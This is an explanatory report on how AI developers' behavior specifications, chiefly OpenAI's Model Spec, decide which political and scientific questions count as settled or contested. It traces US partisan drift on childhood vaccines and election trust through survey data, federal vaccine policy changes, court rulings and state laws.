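# When Neutral Positions Become Partisan: Consequences for Fixed AI Behavior Specifications

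## What is a behavior specification, and what does it treat as neutral?

A behavior specification is a document in which an AI developer states how its model should behave. These models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer trains the model to follow the document, then checks the model's behavior against it. A specification usually covers dangerous requests, honesty, tone and what to do when two instructions conflict. It usually also covers politics and science, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has to be able to respond when someone asks whether an election was stolen or a vaccine is safe.

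Rules on such subjects depend on the company's judgment, at the time of writing, about which questions are settled and which are in dispute. The model can simply answer the settled questions, but it should describe the positions on disputed ones without taking a side. That judgment can go out of date. In the United States, vaccines, the integrity of elections and even the word "misinformation" now divide the two main parties far more than they once did. An unchanged answer that used to pass for plain information can now sound partisan.

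Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that leading developers around the world have begun to publish behavior specifications, and that little independent guidance exists for writing them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec and has revised it repeatedly since the first version in 2024. The Model Spec is a convenient running example because OpenAI (2025) dates each version, has placed the text in the public domain, and illustrates many of the rules with sample answers.

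### How the text reaches the model

A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Publishing a specification doesn't change these numbers, so the document can affect the model's answers only by influencing that training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The company writes down the behavior it wants but leaves out the training method, which may change while the desired behavior stays the same. The document's main readers are people: employees, users, outside researchers, and policymakers.

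One way to teach a model a rule from the specification is by example. Staff, or another model following their instructions, write sample conversations in which the answers follow the rule, and training adjusts the model's parameters until it tends to write similar answers. The Model Spec includes a few such answers. Its approved reply to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" gives the arguments for an increase based on public revenue and fairness, then the risks of lower investment and capital flight, and doesn't take a side.

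In the other large part of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, a human rater or a second model scores each against the rule, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader has to know whether the guidance treats the question as settled or disputed, because an answer that balances two sides loses marks in the first case and a direct answer loses them in the second. Training therefore builds somebody's judgment about the public debate into the model, without a record of when that judgment was made.

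Some developers also train models on the specification itself. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution is a crucial part of Claude's training and directly shapes its behavior. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant written policy and reason about it before replying. The company considers the technique helpful but incomplete.

A system prompt can change a model's behavior without any training. It is a block of instructions that the company places before a conversation, usually hidden from the user. The model processes the instructions anew each time, so changes take effect immediately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that on January 22, 2026, the company changed the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. A similar change could alter a model's political answers just as quickly.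 OpenAI has publicly committed never to use system prompts to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Training takes longer. OpenAI usually aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behavior, and in the October 2025 version it admits that production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The revision of October 29, 2026 keeps that admission, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. Models also depart from the specification because training can accidentally teach the wrong thing and can never cover every situation users will create.

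A model can also give right answers in training for reasons that fail later, a fault that is directly relevant to political subjects. One model might answer every question about vaccine safety correctly because it has learned to repeat the national health agency, while another does so because it has learned to summarize the research. Testers can't distinguish the two models by their answers until the agency's position differs from the research.

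In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. Older models scored lower, though the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI graded them against a version of the spec newer than their training. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by outside researchers, also reports significant gaps between what developers promise in these documents and how their models behave.

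Old models also stay in service. OpenAI's o3 was available by June 2025, and the company scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for August 26, 2026. OpenAI announced four revisions of the Model Spec between those dates. Outside developers could keep using o3 even after its removal from ChatGPT. A corrected rule may therefore reach new models within months but never reach some old ones.

OpenAI says revisions usually come from public feedback, problems that staff notice in development, changes in the company's other policies, or new products or capabilities. It does not list as a separate cause that a question people once agreed on has become a dispute between parties, although such a change could come up in feedback.

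### What counts as neutral

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI placed most of its guidance on political and scientific questions under the heading "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". Questions about fundamental human rights are an exception. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly state that these are wrong.

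A further passage says the model should answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", when a question has no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. OpenAI's example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The model may also explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not issue blanket condemnations or try to persuade the user.

A settled question is one that the model should answer directly, without balancing sides. A contested question is one on which it should present several positions and take none. Under a rule of this type, neutrality means giving each question the treatment its class calls for. "There are several views on that" is a neutral reply to a question about euthanasia, but it is misleading if the question is about the shape of the Earth. If a question is in the wrong class, a model that follows the rule perfectly will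 give a slanted answer.

The objectivity rule is a default with what OpenAI calls "user" authority, so users and the businesses that build on the model can override it with an explicit instruction. For instance, a business may have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The rule is stricter in ChatGPT itself, where the model must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. This report is mostly about the neutrality of the default answer, which a person gets by simply asking.

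A year later OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of the guidance around five values, including honesty and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". User-level principles can still be explicitly overridden.

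### Two tests in one phrase

Many questions are unlike both the flat Earth and euthanasia. In the 2025 text, OpenAI added an instruction about proportion for topics with multiple perspectives. The model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

That phrase combines a test of evidential support, which depends on studies, records and arguments, with a test of acceptance, which depends on how many people hold a view and who they are. While there is a consensus, nobody needs to tell the two apart, because most people hold the view that the evidence supports.

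Suppose the evidence favors a claim so heavily that a fair summary would give the opposing case 5 percent of the space, and suppose that 5 percent of the public rejects the claim. The evidence test and the acceptance test then give the same result. If the consensus breaks and public rejection rises to 35 percent while the evidence stays the same, the opposing case still gets 5 percent of the space under the evidence test but gets 35 percent under the acceptance test. An even average of the two gives it 20 percent.

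OpenAI supplies no weights and presumably doesn't want the model to do such arithmetic, so the people who write the training examples and grade the answers have to judge the balance themselves. Spending a fifth or a third of an answer on a claim with almost no evidence moves toward false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favors one. But limiting the claim to 5 percent of the answer gives a third of the public some reason to think the chatbot now favors the other side.

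The phrase does not specify whose acceptance counts, and much depends on this. Specialists usually accept what the evidence supports, so if their acceptance is what counts, the two tests rarely give different results. Acceptance among the general public can change for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as party loyalty. The same passage gives preference to views that "reliable sources" support, which narrows the range of views but does not settle who decides which sources are reliable.

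A developer could remove the ambiguity by choosing one test. Under an epistemic test, a question is contested only if well-informed people can reasonably disagree on the evidence and arguments. Under a political test, it is contested if it divides the public or the parties, whatever the evidence. There are serious arguments for each test, and the 2025 wording does not specify which one applies.

### The four parts of a topic

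A specification that classifies whole topics will make mistakes even before anyone's opinion changes, because each topic has several parts. A political topic such as vaccination has at least four that can change separately: claims of fact, claims about policy or values, the vocabulary people use, and the sources they trust.

Whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism is a question of fact. Large studies in several countries have found no link, so under OpenAI's rule the model should say that the vaccine does not cause autism. A user may instead ask *why* the vaccine causes autism, which assumes the false claim is true. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how the model should handle false or unsupported premises.

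Whether a state should require the vaccine for school entry is a policy question. Evidence is relevant, such as how easily measles spreads and how far a requirement raises vaccination rates, but no study can determine how much a parent's freedom to refuse should weigh against the safety of a classmate who is too ill to be vaccinated. The model should therefore describe the positions without choosing one. A person can accept every finding about MMR and still oppose the mandate, and two parties could disagree about mandates while agreeing on whether the vaccine causes autism. If a developer classifies the whole topic of vaccines as settled, the model will lecture people about mandates, whereas classifying it all as contested will lead the model to present two sides on autism.

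Words can become partisan even when the facts and policies they describe stay the same. A parent who refuses a school-required vaccine might be called "vaccine-hesitant", "anti-vaccine" or a supporter of "medical freedom", and the school's rule might be called a "requirement" or a "mandate". OpenAI wants the model to avoid subjective terms on sensitive subjects unless it is quoting someone or citing a source. That advice is sound as long as people agree on which terms are subjective. When one party adopts a formerly neutral word, or starts to find it insulting, a model trained on older text will keep using it as before.

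A specification can also treat the authority that the model cites as neutral. For American questions about vaccines, this has usually been the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Instructions to follow the research and to follow the agency produce the same answer as long as the agency reports the research faithfully. But the agency belongs to a department whose head the president appoints, so its guidance can change after an election without any new study to justify it. One party's supporters can also stop trusting the agency even if its guidance stays the same. If the guidance has changed without good reason, a model that defers to the agency risks telling users something false. If only trust has changed, the model's answer is still true, but citing the agency no longer persuades part of the audience.

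### Salience, gaps and drift

Two measures help to describe such changes. Political salience is how much attention and weight an issue gets in party politics at a given time. The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a view. Either can change without the other. Aviation safety may fill the news for weeks after a crash without dividing the parties. Their supporters may also differ by 20 points over a farm subsidy that hardly anyone discusses.

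Partisan drift is the process by which a position once shared across parties comes to be identified with one of them. The usual sign is a widening gap between the parties, but people must also recognize the position as belonging to one side, which is unlikely when they pay little attention to the issue. The parties differ on the farm subsidy, for example, yet almost nobody would think a chatbot that explained it was speaking for a party.

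National averages are a poor way to detect drift. The table gives the percentage of each party that accepts a claim, assuming two parties of equal size and excluding everyone outside them.

| Situation | Party A | Party B | National average | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The parties move apart | 95 | 65 | 80 | 30 |
| Only Party B moves | 80 | 50 | 65 | 30 |
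| Both parties lose confidence | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

When the parties move apart, Party A's gain of 15 points cancels Party B's loss of 15, so the average stays at 80 while the gap between them grows from zero to 30 points. In the last two rows, the average falls to 65 both times, but the parties have divided in only one; in the other, the public as a whole has become less sure. Gains and losses can also cancel when the parties differ in size. If Party A had 60 percent of the population and gained 10 points, a loss of 15 points in Party B would leave the average unchanged.

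This matters for a rule that refers to a "level of acceptance". If the developer measures acceptance across the whole country, the model should give the same answer in the first two rows, with the same tone and the same share of space for doubters. But in the second row, 35 percent of Party B's supporters withhold agreement, compared with 5 percent of Party A's. When the model states the claim without qualification, it is now stating what nearly everyone in one party believes.

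## How did vaccines become a partisan subject?

In June 2016, 83 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine before attending public school. Yam, Kikuchi and Pula (2025) compare that survey with three later ones in *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* In 2016, 91 percent of Republicans thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 88 percent of all adults. A company writing rules for a chatbot that year could reasonably have treated routine childhood vaccination as common ground.

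Pew asked people to choose between two statements. One was that schools should require the vaccine because unvaccinated children may put others at risk. The other was that parents should be able to refuse it, even if that may create health risks for others. The table gives the percentage who chose the requirement. Each party's figures include people who lean toward that party.

| Pew survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
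|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 82 | 79 | 83 | 4 |
| October 2019 | 82 | 79 | 86 | 7 |
| March 2023 | 70 | 57 | 85 | 28 |
| October 2025 | 69 | 52 | 86 | 34 |

Republican support fell by 27 points, while Democratic support barely changed. Most of the Republican drop, 22 points, had happened by March 2023, almost two years before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary, so the federal changes of 2025 and 2026 can't have started the split.

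The pandemic is the likelier cause. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, notes that party has strongly shaped views of the COVID-19 vaccine since it became available to the public in 2021. Governments and employers soon required vaccination for some jobs. In September 2021, President Biden announced that companies with at least 100 workers would have to require either vaccination or weekly testing. Republican-led states sued, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022. Many people presumably extended their view of these mandates to the much older school requirements. Pew's surveys can't prove this, because none took place between October 2019 and March 2023, and much else about the pandemic also made people angry.

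The growing opposition was mainly to vaccine mandates. Between 2019 and 2023 the share of adults who would let parents refuse the MMR vaccine rose from 16 to 28 percent, but the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks stayed at 88 percent. According to Axios' *Public trusts childhood vaccines but support for school mandates wanes* (2023), this suggests that doubts about COVID-19 shots had not made people much more hostile to vaccines in general.

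Other pollsters get somewhat different results. Rodriguez (2025) reports in The 19th on a survey by Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation in which 90 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans backed school requirements, a gap of 22 points. KSL's *Do Americans favor mandatory school vaccines?* gives figures of 86.4 and 53.6 percent from the 2025 American Family Survey, which let people answer "don't know", as 11.4 percent did. The recent trend is also uncertain. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Annenberg study finds sharp rise in support for public-school vaccine mandates* (2025) describes an increase in support since 2023, whereas Pew found a slight fall. But wherever the pollsters give party figures, most Republicans still support the requirement, and a much larger share of Democrats do.

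### Which vaccines divide the parties

Between January 13 and 20, 2026, KFF asked 1,426 adults how confident they were that particular vaccines are safe for children. For MMR and polio, at least eight in ten people in each party were very or somewhat confident. For the COVID-19 vaccine, 79 percent of Democrats were confident, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. The partisan gaps for hepatitis B and flu fell in between, with 85 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans confident in the hepatitis B vaccine, and about eight in ten Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans confident in the flu vaccine. Each party figure has a margin of error of six points, much smaller than the 51-point gap for the COVID-19 vaccine.

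By then the government had stopped recommending the COVID-19, hepatitis B and flu vaccines for all children, but that decision can't fully explain the divisions. Parents were already divided by party over the safety of flu and COVID-19 shots when KFF and the *Washington Post* surveyed them in the summer of 2025, months before the government changed its advice on flu.

The agreement on MMR is also weaker than "eight in ten" suggests, since only 48 percent of adults were "very confident" that it is safe. In Pew's October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, 78 percent of Republicans still thought its benefits outweighed its risks, down 13 points from 2016. Pew also asked about childhood vaccines in general, and found that 74 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans were extremely or very confident that these had had enough safety testing. For the safety of the vaccine schedule, the shares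 were 71 and 32 percent. A developer who saw only these last figures might classify vaccine safety as a disputed subject, but would probably see nothing to worry about in KFF's MMR figures alone.

### Why people object

In the Harvard and de Beaumont survey, 21 percent of adults opposed school vaccine requirements. According to Particle News, 79 percent of these opponents said vaccination should be a parent's choice, while 40 percent cited safety.

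Republicans and Democrats also differ in how much they trust vaccine research. In a Pew survey, 45 percent of Republicans said that drug companies' interests influence medical scientists' findings on childhood vaccines most of the time, while only 35 percent said that the best available evidence does. Among Democrats, the figures were 22 and 66 percent. Citing more research is unlikely to persuade someone who believes that drug companies shape it. Even so, 62 percent of Republicans want scientists to have a major role in childhood vaccine policy, according to *Surveys find strong confidence in childhood vaccines but deepening partisan divides*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. A larger share, 71 percent, want parents of young children to have a major role. Among Democrats, 85 percent want such a role for scientists and 46 percent want one for parents.

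The Trump administration's own case is partly about choice and partly about other countries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) points out that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any comparable nation, and that most of those nations keep vaccination rates high through trust and education, without mandates. The second point is serious. If other countries reach high rates without mandates, then mandates are not always necessary, though a policy that works in a small country with universal health care might not work in Texas. The first point is weaker, because the number of recommended vaccines is not evidence that any one of them is unsafe or useless.

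### What the government changed

Kennedy began with the COVID-19 vaccine. On May 27, 2025, he announced on social media that the government would no longer recommend it for healthy children or healthy pregnant women. KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* (2025) notes that officials presented no new data to support the change.

In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that had advised the government on vaccines since 1964. He said the committee had too many conflicts of interest, and he chose the replacements. The committee reviews evidence in public and votes on recommendations, and the director of the CDC then decides whether to adopt them. In September the new members voted to make COVID-19 vaccination a matter for "shared clinical decision-making", which means that a patient or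 parent decides with a doctor or other health worker instead of following a general recommendation.

On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The agency had long told readers that vaccines do not cause autism. It now said that this claim was not evidence-based because studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It kept the old heading, with an asterisk, citing an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

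A good study can show that any effect must be very small, but no study can rule out an effect of every size. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 children born in Denmark and found no more autism among those who had received the MMR vaccine than among those who had not. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 15 percent lower risk to a 2 percent higher one. That result covers only MMR, but researchers who studied thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, found no link either. The CDC had raised its standard of proof without any discovery to prompt it. From that day, someone who repeated the agency's position would give a different answer about autism than someone who summarized the research.

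The largest change came on January 5, 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a new childhood vaccine schedule. HHS stopped recommending the rotavirus, flu, hepatitis A and meningococcal vaccines for every child and cut the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to one dose. It had already dropped the general recommendation for hepatitis B in December. KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026) reports that CDC experts did not review the new schedule and that ACIP held no public hearing on it. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families (2026) found that the evidence behind the older recommendations had not changed.

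HHS had said that the United States was an outlier among its peers for recommending so many vaccines. KFF found that the new schedule recommended vaccines against fewer diseases than every country HHS used for comparison except Denmark. Ten of those 20 countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, recommended vaccines against 14 or more diseases.

News reports gave different figures for the size of the cut, mostly because they were counting different things. KFF counts 17 diseases reduced to 11, and 13 vaccines reduced to 7. The 7 remaining vaccines cover 11 diseases because two of them, the MMR shot and the shot for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, cover three diseases each. The White House and WHYY's *Here’s what to know about the unprecedented changes to child vaccine recommendations* put the original number of diseases at 18 because they include respiratory syncytial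 virus (RSV), for which babies receive an antibody and not a vaccine. The Public's Radio confused the two counts when it described the change as 17 to 11 "vaccines". All these totals include the COVID-19 and hepatitis B changes of 2025, so the January announcement by itself removed four diseases from the list.

The White House also compares 23 doses in 1980 with at least 84 in 2024. These figures count each part of a combined shot as a separate dose, so the 84 doses came in 57 shots.

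### The courts and the position in late 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the January schedule and set aside the votes of Kennedy's committee, including those on COVID-19 and hepatitis B. He also barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored a federal law requiring such committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people.

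The administration appealed only the decision about the appointees, according to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). At a hearing on October 6, some of the appeals judges doubted whether Murphy had properly explained that part of the order. By then, ACIP had canceled two meetings. Rochelle Walensky, who led the CDC under President Biden, says in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), published on November 10, that the committee cannot meet and that vaccine policy has stalled. HHS is taking nominations for new members until December 31.

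President Trump then issued an executive order on August 10 with a list of recommendations that covers the same 11 diseases as the blocked schedule (White House, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans*, 2026). He also advised states to consider updating their school requirements to match, and favored splitting MMR into three separate shots, which no manufacturer makes for the American market (CIDRAP, *An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*). The President can't change the official schedule by executive order, because only the CDC's director can do that, after an open meeting of ACIP (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2026).

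A parent who asks in December 2026 which vaccines the American government recommends can find two lists. The shorter one has no legal force as a schedule, but it has the President's name on it.

### Trust in the CDC

Republicans lost trust in the CDC first. In 2020, 90 percent of them trusted it for information about the coronavirus, as did 85 percent of all adults, according to KFF. By 2023, only about four in ten Republicans trusted it on vaccines. The two questions differ, but not enough to explain such a large drop. In September 2023, 88 percent of Democrats still trusted the CDC. After the administration changed, that share fell to 64 percent in September 2025 and 55 percent in January 2026.

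Republican trust in the CDC rose only briefly, so the parties did not trade places. KFF found it about ten points higher in April 2025 than in 2023, but by January 2026 it was back to 43 percent. The partisan gap had shrunk from roughly 45 points to 12 as the parties came closer to agreeing that the CDC is unreliable. Looking only at the gap would have made this seem like an improvement.

Another poll found that Republicans trust the CDC far more than Democrats do. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports Harvard findings that trust in the agency's health recommendations fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats between 2025 and 2026, and rose from 63 to 67 percent among Republicans. Harvard asked about health recommendations in general, while KFF asked about reliable information on vaccines, which may explain some of the difference. Both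 found a steep fall among Democrats, but which party now trusts the CDC more seems to depend on the question asked.

Kennedy had predicted that the new schedule would rebuild trust. In a January KFF poll, 53 percent of people who had heard of the schedule said it made them trust the federal health agencies less, and 14 percent said it made them trust the agencies more.

### State laws that followed the committee

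States, not the federal government, decide which vaccines children need for school. For decades, though, many had relied heavily on ACIP's recommendations. ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025), from the association of state and territorial health officials, counted nearly 600 statutes and regulations that mention the committee, in 49 states, three territories and Washington, D.C. These rules govern school entry, what insurers must pay for, which shots a pharmacist may give and what hospitals tell new parents.

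Lawyers distinguish between rules with a fixed-date reference, which adopt an outside authority's guidance as it stood on a stated date, and rules with a moving reference, which adopt whatever guidance is current when someone applies the rule. Most of ASTHO's examples are moving references. Vermont lets pharmacy technicians give vaccines under ACIP's recommendations "as those recommendations may be updated from time to time". Delaware requires insurers to cover routine immunizations for which an ACIP recommendation is "in effect".

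When a state ties its vaccine rules to ACIP's recommendations, ACIP can review a better vaccine, the CDC can adopt its recommendation, and the state's rules are updated without a vote in the legislature. But if ACIP stops recommending a vaccine, a pharmacist may lose the authority to give it even though no state official has decided anything. Legislators had left future decisions to a committee, and probably few of them imagined a health secretary replacing all its members at once.

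The effect of a change in the committee's recommendations depends on the wording of each law. Hawaii's health department "may" adopt the recommendations, so it can also decline to. Federal law requires most insurers to cover vaccines recommended under shared clinical decision-making, so moving a vaccine into that category did not end free coverage. Reducing the HPV recommendation to one dose did remove the legal duty to pay for a second, though insurers promised to keep paying through 2026. New Mexico requires school immunizations to conform to the recommendations of both ACIP and the AAP, which became harder when the two disagreed.

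A moving reference also fails when the authority does nothing. Since 1993, ACIP has decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children program provides to children from poorer families. While the committee cannot meet, nobody can add a vaccine to the program in the usual way. A CIDRAP headline from September 2026 describes one result: "CDC inaction delays COVID shots for low-income children."

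A developer faces the same choice between a moving reference and a fixed-date one, even if it doesn't notice. An instruction to follow the CDC's current advice is a moving reference. But a model that learned the CDC's advice from text written before 2025, and can't look up anything newer, behaves as if it had been given a fixed-date reference, even though nobody chose the date.

### What the states did instead

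A 2025 Colorado law uses a fixed date. If ACIP's recommendations "are repealed, modified, or otherwise no longer in effect", the state insurance commissioner may require insurers to follow the version that was in effect in January 2025. This protects coverage from anything the new committee does, good or bad, and anyone can look up exactly what the rule requires. But the list becomes more outdated over time. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first mRNA flu vaccine in the summer of 2026, too late for a list from January 2025 to include it. The list also lacks the earlier measles dose for babies during the current outbreak, which Walensky gives as an example of an overdue decision. Colorado allowed for this by letting the commissioner follow a state task force of nurses and doctors instead.

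Most of the states that left the federal schedule turned to a medical society, usually the AAP. Such a society has the expertise and updates its advice, and no president appoints its leaders. But voters can't remove those leaders, and a private society lacks the government's resources and has other interests, including those of its members. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' recommendations "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one" and said they could not replace a working ACIP.

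States' choice of vaccine guidance also splits largely by party, which is a further problem for anyone who needs a source that both parties accept. By May 2026, KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) listed 29 states and the District of Columbia as using a non-federal source for at least some childhood vaccines, and 27 of these 30 did so for all of them. The list included every jurisdiction with a Democratic leader but only five of the 26 states with Republican governors. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026) had counted 28 in January, including the District. News From The States reported that Virginia joined in February, shortly after a Democrat became governor. The AAP was also the lead plaintiff against Kennedy. Its medical advice may be as sound as ever, but a Republican who hears a chatbot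 cite the AAP instead of the CDC could fairly guess that the states doing the same are mostly led by Democrats.

A state body is the remaining option. Another Colorado law moved the list of school vaccines from ACIP to the state board of health, which must consider advice from ACIP and four medical societies. Officials who answer to the state's voters then make the decision, and the law can still be followed when the experts disagree. But politicians choose such boards too, so a new governor could do to one what Kennedy did to ACIP, though only one state would be affected. Boards in different states may also give different answers, which is awkward for a family that moves and for a chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives.

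State legislatures have also fought over vaccines. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* cites a *New York Times* count of more than 400 vaccine measures between August 2025 and July 2026, of which 209 aimed to weaken vaccine rules or public trust in vaccines. Only nine bills became law, and no state abolished its core school vaccine requirements, though Arizona and New Hampshire came close. A dozen states passed laws to protect the older recommendations.

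## How did trust in elections come to depend on party?

Confidence in elections rises and falls with the results, whereas the parties have moved steadily apart on school vaccine requirements since 2019. Before the 2024 presidential election, Democrats trusted the vote count far more than Republicans did, but that gap almost vanished within days of Donald Trump's victory. Republicans' doubts about the 2020 election, which Trump lost, have lasted much longer.

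### What "election integrity" covers

"Trust in elections" covers at least four questions. Who won a given election is a question of fact, and officials and courts normally answer it within weeks. How often people vote illegally is also a question of fact, but it is harder to answer because nobody can count fraud that goes unnoticed. Whether voters should have to show photo ID, or be free to vote by mail, is a policy question. Researchers can estimate how many eligible people a rule turns away and how much fraud it stops, but people will still weigh those two things differently. Whether to trust election officials depends partly on their record, which is a matter of fact, and partly on a guess about how they will act in the future.

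The parties split over fraud first. Gallup's *Partisan Split on Election Integrity Gets Even Wider* reports that since 2004 Republicans have grown more worried about ineligible people voting and Democrats less worried. In April 2026, 79 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans told Pew that the statement "No ineligible voters are permitted to vote" described American elections at least somewhat well. Daniller's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) notes that these views have barely changed since Pew first asked in 2018, so the split is older than the dispute over the 2020 election. Taken literally, the statement is false, because a very small number of ineligible people do vote. In 2024, Georgia's Republican secretary of state checked the voter rolls and found 20 noncitizens among 8.2 million registered voters.

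Mail voting became partisan later. In 2005 a bipartisan commission led by Jimmy Carter and James Baker called absentee ballots the largest source of potential voter fraud, a warning that would now sound Republican. In 2018, 57 percent of Republicans told Pew that anyone should be able to vote early or absentee without giving a reason. By 2021, after Trump had spent much of 2020 attacking mail ballots, only 38 percent agreed. Photo ID has never divided voters this way. In a Pew survey from August 2025, 95 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats favored requiring it. A chatbot that described voter ID as only a Republican demand would therefore misrepresent most Democrats.

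Democrats' and Republicans' trust in state and local election officials has recently converged. Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026) found that 72 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans expected their state or local government to run a fair and accurate election. PBS News' *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows* reported that confidence had fallen 16 points among Democrats since October 2024 and risen 3 points among Republicans. The gap shrank from about 21 points to 2, mostly because Democrats lost confidence.

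### Confidence before the vote

Gallup has asked since 2004 whether people are confident that Americans' votes for president will be accurately cast and counted. Republicans were more confident than Democrats in 2004, and by 2008 the two parties were level. In 2016, 85 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans were confident. Almost all of that 30-point gap came from a 28-point rise in Democrats' confidence since 2008, while Republicans' confidence had stayed about the same. Republican confidence then fell to 44 percent in 2020 and 28 percent in 2024. Since 84 percent of Democrats were confident in 2024, the gap reached a record 56 points. Nationally, 57 percent of people were confident in 2024, almost the same as the 59 percent in 2008.

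Some Republican doubt also predates 2020. During the 2016 campaign, when Trump was already calling the system rigged, Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of his supporters were very confident that their own vote would be counted accurately, compared with 67 percent of Hillary Clinton's. Substantial majorities of George W. Bush's voters in 2004 and John McCain's in 2008 had expressed confidence.

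In its more recent surveys, Pew asks people how confident they are that the coming November's elections will be fair and accurate. The table gives the percentage who were very or somewhat confident. Each party's figures again include people who lean toward it.

| Pew survey | President | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Trump | 59 | 75 | 46 | 29 |
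| August 2022 | Biden | 64 | 46 | 81 | 35 |
| July 2024 | Biden | 61 | 47 | 77 | 30 |
| July 2026 | Trump | 55 | 55 | 58 | 3 |

The gap was similar in size in 2020 and 2022, but it had changed direction. In 2026 it nearly closed, mainly because Democrats' confidence fell by 19 points. Trump had returned to office and was trying to expand federal authority over elections, which the Constitution leaves to the states and Congress.

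Other polls from the same period gave quite different results. An October 2025 Center Square poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Young adults not confident in 2026 election fairness*, found 72 percent of Republicans and 47 percent of Democrats confident that the 2026 elections would be fair. A year later, the Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) put confidence at 38 percent among Republican voters and 55 percent among Democratic voters. Differences in wording probably explain much of this. The Associated Press counted only people with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, whereas Pew and Center Square also included those who were "somewhat" confident. But the three polls together don't support a simple statement about which party trusts elections more.

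Confidence also depends on the method of voting. Before the 2026 midterms, both parties' voters were broadly confident in the count of votes cast in person. For mail ballots, San Bernardino American News' *Public Confidence in U.S. Elections* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 64 percent of Democratic voters and 42 percent of Republican voters were confident in the count. The Democratic figure was 88 percent in 2022. Pew finished the survey before the Justice Department sued California to stop it from counting some mailed ballots, so the lawsuit can't have caused that drop.

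### The winner effect

After an election, supporters of the winning side usually report more confidence in it, and supporters of the losing side report less. Political scientists call this the winner effect and have found it in many countries. Thad Kousser, who co-directs an election research center at the University of California San Diego, compares it to asking basketball fans after an overtime game whether they trust the referees.

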